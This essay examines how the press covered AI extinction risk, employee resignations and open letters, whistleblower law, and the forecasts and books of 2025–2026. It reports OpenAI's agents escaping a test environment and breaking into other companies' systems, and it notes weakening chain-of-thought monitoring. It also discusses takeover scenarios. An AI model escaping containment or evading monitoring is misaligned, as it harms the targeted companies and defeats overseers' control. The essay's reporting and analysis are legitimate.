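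*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), an earlier preprint by the same team, covered 27 countries over the same period. It used a narrower category, existential risks, which included both threats to humanity's survival and losses of control that lead to war. These risks appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects, compared with about 25% for economic risks, 13.6% for privacy problems and 13.0% for discrimination. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risks, less than 3% of the 42,853 AI articles the team had collected.

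GPT-4o was less reliable on this task, scoring only 0.60 overall, though it found at least 70% of the existential risks that people had identified in a test sample. If it missed 30% throughout and had no false positives, the true share of articles mentioning existential risk would still be only about 10%. Existential risk got almost four times as much coverage as environmental harm, which appeared in 1.86% of the articles. Anyone who thinks AI's energy and water use deserves more attention than extinction could fairly object to that ratio.

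Coverage differed somewhat by political leaning. In the 27-country sample, existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. The six-country study, which examined leaning only in the United States, found a similar contrast within the safety category, where right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind and left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with flimsy safeguards. The study illustrates this contrast with quotations but gives no counts, and only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets. The most common worry in those articles was malicious use, which included governments making AI "woke".

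The Swedish and international studies found that extinction was a minority topic, covered far less than more immediate harms. Ryazanov and colleagues' finding that fraud drove much of the new alarm fits with this. The studies are harder to reconcile on whether extinction's share of coverage rose. It probably did in Sweden, where articles about long-term risks were rare before 2023, but the American and British evidence is inconclusive. Allaham and his co-authors report averages over almost three years, which could hide a sharp peak in the spring and summer of 2023.

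### Who gets quoted

Journalists covering AI have long relied on a small group of experts. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research on 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Women made up 6% of the experts, and academics received less attention than people from industry.

ChatGPT seems to have strengthened the position of people in power. Words for leaders, such as "CEO", became about 1.7 times as common relative to all other frames after its release. Words for speaking and reporting also increased, although some of that increase came from journalists quoting chatbots.

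The media-measurement firm CARMA analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and reported in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* that Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Elon Musk 27%. Nvidia's Jensen Huang received 13%, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who talks about risk more than most executives, received 4%. The figures include coverage on any subject, so they don't show how many people read Altman's or Musk's warnings.

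In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied three leading American dailies and found that coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. If industry sources mostly make coverage more positive, their prominence is unlikely to explain negative coverage in general, though a chief executive's prediction of catastrophe is still unusually newsworthy.

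In Sweden, by contrast, academics wrote or co-wrote ten of the 11 opinion pieces on long-term risk, while politicians and campaign groups wrote none. Computer scientists didn't write any either. They were the largest group among the academic authors overall, but they wrote mostly about short-term risk. This pattern gave Swedish readers little reason to think that two of the world's most famous computer scientists, Hinton and Bengio, were warning about extinction.

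### Only utopia or doom?

Weiss-Blatt argues in Freethink that the press presents a false choice: "AI will save us all, or AI will kill us all." She accepts that journalists cover the possibilities in between, but thinks these get too little attention and debate. She also thinks coverage has focused far more on doom than on utopia, partly because frightening stories attract readers.

Much of what newspapers print about AI predicts neither utopia nor doom. In the 27-country study, half of the articles on negative effects concerned societal risks such as job losses and political deception. Of the 74 Swedish pieces, 11 were about long-term risk and the coders labelled two as techno-optimism, which leaves 61 in between. Vicsek and colleagues found that the American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures.

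Some of her evidence is also weaker than it looks. She cites a study of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. The other 87% did not necessarily predict doom, and the same study described the framing as "more nuanced than a simple dichotomy between positive and negative". By contrast, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, studied 1,682 headlines in ten American and European newspapers and found that positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after ChatGPT, although the gap narrowed.

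They also built an index of "AI anxiety", which rises when headlines treat AI as an independent agent, mention dangers such as an uprising, or use clickbait techniques. After ChatGPT's release, the index fell by about 7% in the five national papers and rose by about 61% in the five regional ones. It generally rose in the papers whose AI coverage had grown fastest, perhaps because their reporters were new to the subject. Weiss-Blatt's criticism may therefore apply more to newsrooms that took up the subject in 2023 than to those with specialists.

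The press also doesn't seem to cover AI more negatively than other subjects. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared coverage from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimated that 33.1% of North American AI stories were negative, against 40.8% of comparison stories, which came from search results that mentioned AI only in passing or matched by accident. These are an imperfect stand-in for ordinary news. North American AI stories were far more negative than those in the other regions, but so were the North American comparison stories.

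Weiss-Blatt's claims about audiences are better supported. In mid-2023, Guardian journalist Steve Rose reported that the paper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had attracted five times as many readers as its article on best cases. Ian Hogarth's essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. None of these content analyses weights articles by readership. If extinction stories make up 3% of articles but draw several times the usual audience, they account for much more than 3% of readership. Two examples can't establish the size of this effect, and both concern what readers chose to click on, which editors only partly control.

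The journalists she interviewed gave other reasons for dark coverage. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that congratulating a company on its AI doesn't hold anyone to account. Karen Hao, then at the Wall Street Journal, said that long-term worries grow out of real short-term ones, which will get worse if nobody deals with them.

Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to explain who is issuing a warning and who funds them, look beyond the two extremes, avoid describing AI as if it were human, and favor balanced sources who offer evidence over the loudest pundits. Most of this is good advice for covering any prediction about AI. Reporters should look just as closely at who profits from an optimistic forecast, since the American dailies were more positive when vendors were the only sources quoted.

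### Coverage since 2024

All the studies that measure extinction coverage use articles published before its largest wave, which followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. The international samples end in October 2024, and even Piper and Pearman's paper, published in October 2026, uses articles from at least two years earlier.

One content analysis, CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026), does extend into 2026, covering 6,006 articles published between January and June by 500 outlets in 45 markets. Its title page describes a shift "from productivity tool to strategic infrastructure", and it closely examines military uses of AI, a backlash among young people and the role of chief executives. But its coverage ends more than two months before Coxon resigned, so the low shares from 2022 to 2024 can't be used to dismiss complaints about coverage in autumn 2026.

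## Employees who warned about their companies

Hinton was already famous when he left Google, but most of the employees who have warned about AI companies since then were not, and reporters listened to them because of where they worked. Employees may know how their company tests its models, what it spends on safety or how its managers respond to bad news, which outsiders rarely learn. They may also predict that AI will one day escape human control, but their jobs give them much less insight into that, because nobody at these companies has seen a superintelligence.

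An employee's observations and predictions deserve different amounts of trust. Someone who risks a fortune to give a warning probably believes it, but may still be mistaken.

### Three people leave OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote a well-known AI forecast, quit OpenAI in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI). In an interview with Fortune (2024), he described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, which he was well placed to notice. He also thought OpenAI was close to building AGI and was not ready for it. That was a forecast, and others at the company with the same information disagreed.

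Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control superintelligent systems, resigned the following month. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Leike knew how OpenAI treated his team, so his post is testimony about the company's priorities. But he was also a manager complaining that his department came second, and managers often think that. He moved to Anthropic, a competitor, so leaving did not end his career in the field.

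Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left in the same month as Leike. Lichtenberg counts this among the safety-motivated exits because it followed disputes about safety and Sam Altman's brief removal as chief executive. But Sutskever didn't issue a warning, and in his farewell post he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. His departure may have had a lot to do with safety, but it is poor evidence of what he had seen at the company.

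### A lifelong ban on criticism

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the document, as saying that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. This was a reason to be careful in interpreting what former employees said, or didn't say, in the spring of 2024.

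Staff who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused even though his equity made up, by his own estimate, 85% of his family's net worth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts its value at nearly $2 million.

Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company apologised and promised to remove the terms from future contracts. Kokotajlo did not lose the money he had risked, but he couldn't have known that when he refused, so his refusal is still good evidence that he meant what he said.

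The agreement also makes the silence of other former employees very weak evidence either way, because complaining could cost a person most of their savings. Before Piper's report, an outsider might have reasoned that things at OpenAI were probably fine, since dozens of people had left and hardly any had complained.

### Thirteen signatures and few details

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six withheld their names. The signatories listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction, and asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, set up anonymous reporting and stop retaliating against staff who speak publicly. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these "focus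 on illegal activity" and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the group called the company reckless but gave few details. *The Open Letter*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, was harsher. Its author had expected to read about bias, misinformation and loss of control, and complained that the signatories were instead worried about "a piece of paper they signed".

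That criticism seems unfair, because the letter names those dangers, and people bound by confidentiality agreements can't easily publish the details. But the critics were right that readers had nothing to check. The letter is strong evidence that contracts were stopping employees from talking, and Piper's documents confirmed this. It adds little evidence about extinction beyond showing that thirteen people took the possibility seriously.

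The letter's request for legal protection got further than most requests in open letters. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, credits the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork with helping to convince lawmakers that AI companies' employees needed a specific whistleblower law. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill in May 2025.

### Four alarms in February

Mrinank Sharma chose to resign from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and wrote in a post that "the world is in peril". According to Lichtenberg, the post appeared on about a million people's screens within 48 hours. Sharma blamed a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and said almost nothing about Anthropic that a reader could check. The post reads more like a prediction, or perhaps an expression of a mood, than testimony.

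KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* described three more cases from the same month. A researcher quit over plans to put advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would let OpenAI manipulate users. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed the release of AI erotica. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false". An engineer posted that he could finally feel "the existential threat" of AI, and alluded to widespread job losses.

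None of the three OpenAI cases was about extinction, not even the one that used the word "existential", but a reader who saw these headlines together with Sharma's could easily conclude that people were leaving the AI companies because they feared for humanity. Tech Brew (2026) argued that so many prominent exits in so short a time pointed to an ethical problem, though it also noted that turnover at big technology firms isn't unusual. Whether the exits do point to an ethical problem depends on how many such exits we should have expected anyway.

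### Twenty warnings or five

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each of whom decides independently whether to quit and issue a public warning. If the company's technology is dangerous, 2% of them do so each year. If it is not, 0.5% still do, because some people are anxious, mistaken or angry with their boss.

Now an outsider hears that somebody has quit and warned. The probability of at least one such warning in a year is

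- if the danger is real: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.9999%
- if it is not: 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%

The outsider was almost certain to hear a warning whether or not the danger was real. Someone who started out thinking there was a 10% chance of danger should therefore still think it is about 10%, even if the resignation was sincere, brave and well written.

Counting the warnings is far more informative. A dangerous company produces 20 a year on average and a safe one produces five. Exactly 20 warnings would be about 380,000 times as likely at the dangerous company as at the safe one, while exactly five would be about 3,600 times as likely at the safe one. Only counts of 11 or more are likelier at the dangerous company, so a year with only three or four warnings should reassure the outsider.

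No real evidence about extinction is anywhere near that strong, so the model must leave out something important. One problem is that AI companies hire many people because those people already worry about AI, and some of them may be ready to quit and warn whatever they find. Suppose this raises the rate at a safe company from 0.5% to 1.5%. Twenty warnings are then only about twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so the same number of warnings provides almost none of the evidence it did before.

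Employees also copy one another. If one respected engineer resigns and 19 friends follow, outsiders have learned about only one independent decision. Employees can also stay quiet because everyone around them is quiet. Non-disparagement agreements also push the number who speak out towards zero, at safe and dangerous companies alike.

More fundamentally, the example assumes that staff can tell whether the danger is real. That is plausible for a badly secured test environment, but much less so for a system that nobody has built. Employees who warn about such a system are mostly reacting to arguments that outsiders can read for themselves, so the two rates might be nearly equal.

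The rates in the example are made up and don't fit the real companies. LinkedIn listed about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026. If even 0.5% of them quit with a warning each year, that would be about 130 people. Lichtenberg counted five notable exits or mass statements since 2023. The true rates must be much lower, or most warnings go unnoticed, and nobody has measured either. The example still shows why a reporter covering a resignation should ask how many people left without complaint and how many stayed.

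### More than a thousand employees who stayed

The employee statement with the most signatures did not require anyone to resign. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, and Willison (2026) reported a total of 1,324 by 2 August. Sutskever and Leike both signed.

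The newsletter writer thezvi reprinted the employees' letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which insiders are qualified to report. It then warns of "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It makes a modest request, that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down in case they are ever needed.

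The statement doesn't mention extinction, and signatories interpreted it very differently. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan would be negligent. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to kill everyone, complained that the text was still "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while many signatories meant human extinction. Thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was the right choice because it allowed more people to sign. Because of that ambiguity, the number of signatories is not a count of AI employees who fear extinction.

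Most people risked little by signing the statement, and they were not defying management. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed it. Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories kept their names off the public list, so nearly a quarter may have expected signing to harm them in some way.

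According to one tally that thezvi reprinted, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed the statement, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Employees who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree, since many may never have seen the statement or may work in sales. The gap between companies could reflect what their staff know. It could equally reflect whom they hire, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over concerns about how it was run and have always advertised their focus on safety.

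Critics soon claimed that the signatories wanted to hype their products or shut out competitors. Robert O'Callahan (2026) replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He is probably right about the people he knew, but a company's leaders may have commercial motives even when its employees are sincere.

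A week after the petition was published, Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office announced his support in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), citing both the employees and the recent hacks by AI models. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call from state lawmakers for companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. The lawmakers used the phrase "pace the frontier", which suggests that they took at least their wording from the employees.

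### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not said publicly what each person did.

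The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She once opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
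- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. Board members and executives knew about this, according to the letter, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

The two accounts agree on some facts. Wang agrees that she opened a sensitive email, and Korbak agrees that he talked to METR. They disagree with OpenAI about whether this broke the rules in force at the time, and the letter says the company was still writing some of those rules during the investigation. Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair, an overreaction or retaliation. OpenAI's dismissal of another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 is also hard to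 judge. Thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, relays his claim that a memo he had written about security led the company to fire him rather than impose a lesser penalty, but this is only his account.

Safety staff watch for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The letter's most important observation, whoever is right about the dismissals, is that this is becoming less reliable. The three researchers cite a drop in OpenAI's Astra models, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said publicly that the trend is negative. The researchers also predict that "something truly catastrophic" becomes more likely if staff are afraid to raise problems, which is plausible but much harder to check.

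Also unlike Kokotajlo and Leike, these three lost their jobs before they spoke publicly. Their case is therefore better evidence about how freely employees can speak than about the danger of AI. If they are right that their colleagues are now afraid to speak, fewer warnings from OpenAI employees will not mean that the danger has decreased.

Outside investigators can sometimes test what insiders report. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A court can examine emails and logs to decide whether the allegations are true, but it cannot test a prediction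 about superintelligence that way.

### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. No federal statute covers private employees in general, though some cover particular industries, such as railways and food. The most important law for AI staff, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which bars companies from punishing workers who report legal violations to the government or their managers. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected legal violation.

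If a company releases a model that tests show can help someone build a biological weapon, and no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 doesn't protect a tester who reports it to the government. California's newer AI law, SB 53, protects some safety disclosures like this, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that the feared harm must be catastrophic, meaning that it would kill or injure over 50 people or do $1 billion worth of damage. A few states go further. Illinois, for example, protects any employee who in good faith reports a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

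Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would apply a similar standard to AI employees nationwide, who would need only a reasonable belief in the danger. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements against them or force their complaints into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As of August, Congress had not passed either.

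Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but see three gaps. It would not punish a company merely for writing an illegal gag clause into a contract, though such clauses frighten people even when no court would enforce them. Financial regulators can already fine companies for this, and one company paid $18 million. The bill also leaves out unpaid outside testers and doesn't clearly forbid a company from taking back equity, the threat Kokotajlo faced. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) add in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could miss evaluators whom companies contract to test their models.

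State protections may not last either. A coalition of whistleblower groups warned in a letter that if Congress overrode state AI laws, it would remove these protections before anything replaced them (Transparency International U.S., 2025).

Even a stronger bill would do little to protect most of the people in this section, because they addressed the public. AIWI (2026), a non-profit that advises AI whistleblowers, lists supervisors, regulators and Congress as the bill's protected channels, so a resignation post on X would not qualify. The standard is also easier to meet with an observation than with a forecast. A report that agents keep escaping from a test environment describes a specific danger, but an employee who reports that superintelligence will probably kill everyone may have trouble persuading a judge that the danger is specific.

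## A book, a forecast and a petition in 2025

A year after Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI could overtake humanity within three years. A book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and a petition to ban superintelligence followed that autumn, also aimed at a wide audience. Unlike Kokotajlo's account of working at OpenAI, none of the three depends on inside knowledge. Each presents an argument about the future for the public to accept, or at least take a side on.

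### A story with dates

The scenario follows OpenBrain, an invented company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. A "progress multiplier" measures the speed-up. At 1.5, a week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, and by the end of that year its systems outdo humans at everything. The story has two endings, which Rodriguez and Cox of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarise as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

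"AI 2027" states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that it is not recommending anything. Its authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and offered prizes for rival scenarios. They also wanted to spark a broad conversation, and Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging. His co-authors credit him with "the fun parts of the story".

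In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine. The detail can mislead casual readers, because a vivid story often feels more likely than a vague one, even though each added event makes it less likely to happen as told.

The scenario drew public attention. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025 (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Rodriguez wrote that over a million people, including US Vice President JD Vance, read the scenario in its first few weeks. That is good evidence that it was visible at the top of the government, but not that Vance believed it or did anything differently because of it.

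### Why a research institute turned to the public

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book as part of a change of strategy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He soon decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. By the end of 2020, Soares had written that its latest research push had "largely failed".

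In an update on its mission, MIRI (2024) gave two reasons for putting policy and communication ahead of research. First, it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 was more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Second, people were listening to warnings about AI. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that year, majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking those present for their p(doom).

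MIRI also described the public statements of Hinton and Bengio and the one-sentence Statement of 2023 as seemingly "pivotal". This is rare direct testimony that those warnings influenced an organisation, though MIRI already agreed with them.

The institute thought its new plan to work on policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan was even less likely to. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented. She thought MIRI was still better at research, and that giving technical evidence to government scientists and company decision makers would achieve more than making philosophical arguments to the public.

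MIRI then adopted a blunt communications strategy, aimed at convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, but it also needed to reach the public, because elected officials like to please their constituents. When advisers urged the institute to be more diplomatic, it replied that many other groups already gave the public a watered-down version of what they believed in private. The plan included "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and an online reference for details the book would leave out.

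### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Most of the warnings in earlier sections were about a risk of extinction, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider it close to certain if that condition is met.

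MIRI (2025) reports that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller and that its authors had many conversations with policymakers. The book's website carries praise from Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House security adviser. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, adds endorsements from more former security officials, including Fiona Hill. These endorsements are hand-picked, but they show that speaking frankly about extinction doesn't put off everyone with a background in government.

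The book also reached Congressman Brad Sherman, who held it up at a congressional hearing, recommended it and remarked that the title said it all. He had been giving speeches about the dangers of superintelligence since at least 2007, so the book probably didn't change his mind.

### What the reviewers made of it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI hype, reviewed the book for the Times Literary Supplement. He objected that it never shows convincingly how extinction would happen. This challenges the last step of the argument, since AI systems might take power from people without killing everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus placed the truth somewhere between Max Tegmark, who called it the most important book of the decade, and the New York Times, which had likened it to Scientology. He advised against both panic and dismissal.

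Yudkowsky and Soares tell one story in which an AI kills everyone, but only as an illustration. Their general answer to objections like Marcus's is an analogy with chess, where you can predict that a top program will beat you without being able to predict its moves.

The chess analogy is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands the exact moves, but a less convincing one to Marcus. We know that chess programs beat people because they have done so in many games that started from equal positions. A strong player who started with an extra queen might win. Humanity would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies. The disagreement is largely about how much that head start is worth, and the analogy works only if it is worth very little.

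Other reviewers were divided, and individual reviews were often mixed. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with premises it never fully explains. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but described it as a chore to read. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, called the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. Its author was not persuaded of the thesis, because the book skipped crucial counterarguments, but would still happily recommend it.

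Reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the Guardian, Shariatmadari (2025) pointed out that history is full of failed predictions of catastrophe, including Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari added that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

Scott Alexander also reviewed the book. In *Book Review* he recalled asking MIRI why he should fund it rather than its more polished rivals, and being told "moral clarity". He described most people in AI safety, himself included, as uncertain and confused, which helps explain why a message of near certainty stood out.

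### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably. The short introduction reprinted in *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) lists the concerns behind the demand, from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security and "even potential human extinction".

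This order suited the audience. According to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), more than 700 people had signed at launch, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. The launch release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also named Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mary Robinson, the former Irish president. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. But the best-known political figures among them had left office, so their signatures aren't evidence of a reader in government.

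The number of signatures passed 15,000 on the first day, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015, over four times as many as the Pause letter received. As with that letter, the total doesn't show how many signatories fear extinction.

The new request was more drastic than the earlier call for a six-month pause, because the prohibition would last until scientists agreed. Scientists as eminent as Hinton and LeCun have disagreed for years about the danger, and the text doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists. A supporter could reply that a technology that might kill everyone should have to meet a high standard. Even so, some signatories may have imagined a delay of a few years and others a permanent ban.

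### Later, then sooner

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", kept revising their dates. The table shows when they thought there would be an even chance that AI had matched top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some older figures used looser definitions.

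| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (scenario published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Neither man's median estimate, the figure given in the table, was 2027 when they published a scenario with that year in its title. They had used the mode, the single most likely year. If a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and spreads the rest thinly over later years, the mode is 2027 but the median falls in 2029. The forecast also gives an 80% chance that the event doesn't happen in 2027. In his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander did tell readers to think of the story as a fast scenario, at roughly the 80th percentile.

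Few people remembered this, since a title like "AI 2027" was bound to reach more readers than a footnote about percentiles. In the winter of 2025–26 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and others had exaggerated the delay by comparing its old mode with newer medians or model outputs. The forecast had moved later, as the table shows, and the project admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently.

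Then the estimates moved the other way. In April 2026 the project cited faster progress in AI coding than it had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines slightly. The big change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It defines this as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Kokotajlo wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

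Their main evidence was a report on Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, which spent 11 weeks studying the company, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, or from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions about how hard the tests were. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of their scenario.

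Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speed-up had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. A result that surprising is a good reason both to revise the forecast and to doubt the model, and one of their new estimates comes from the same model, using only the simulated futures that fit METR's figures. They also made several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and warned that the post might contain errors because they had written it quickly.

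Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, before he changed his mind. He argued that evidence about AI research can't show that AI will soon surpass people in every other field, where good data may be much harder to collect. He also suspected that Anthropic's researchers had simply been given far more computing power for experiments, and that they overestimated how much AI helped them. In informal polls, they reported speed-ups of up to 12 times. He calculated that even a speed-up of 7 times would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. A survey of OpenAI's researchers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

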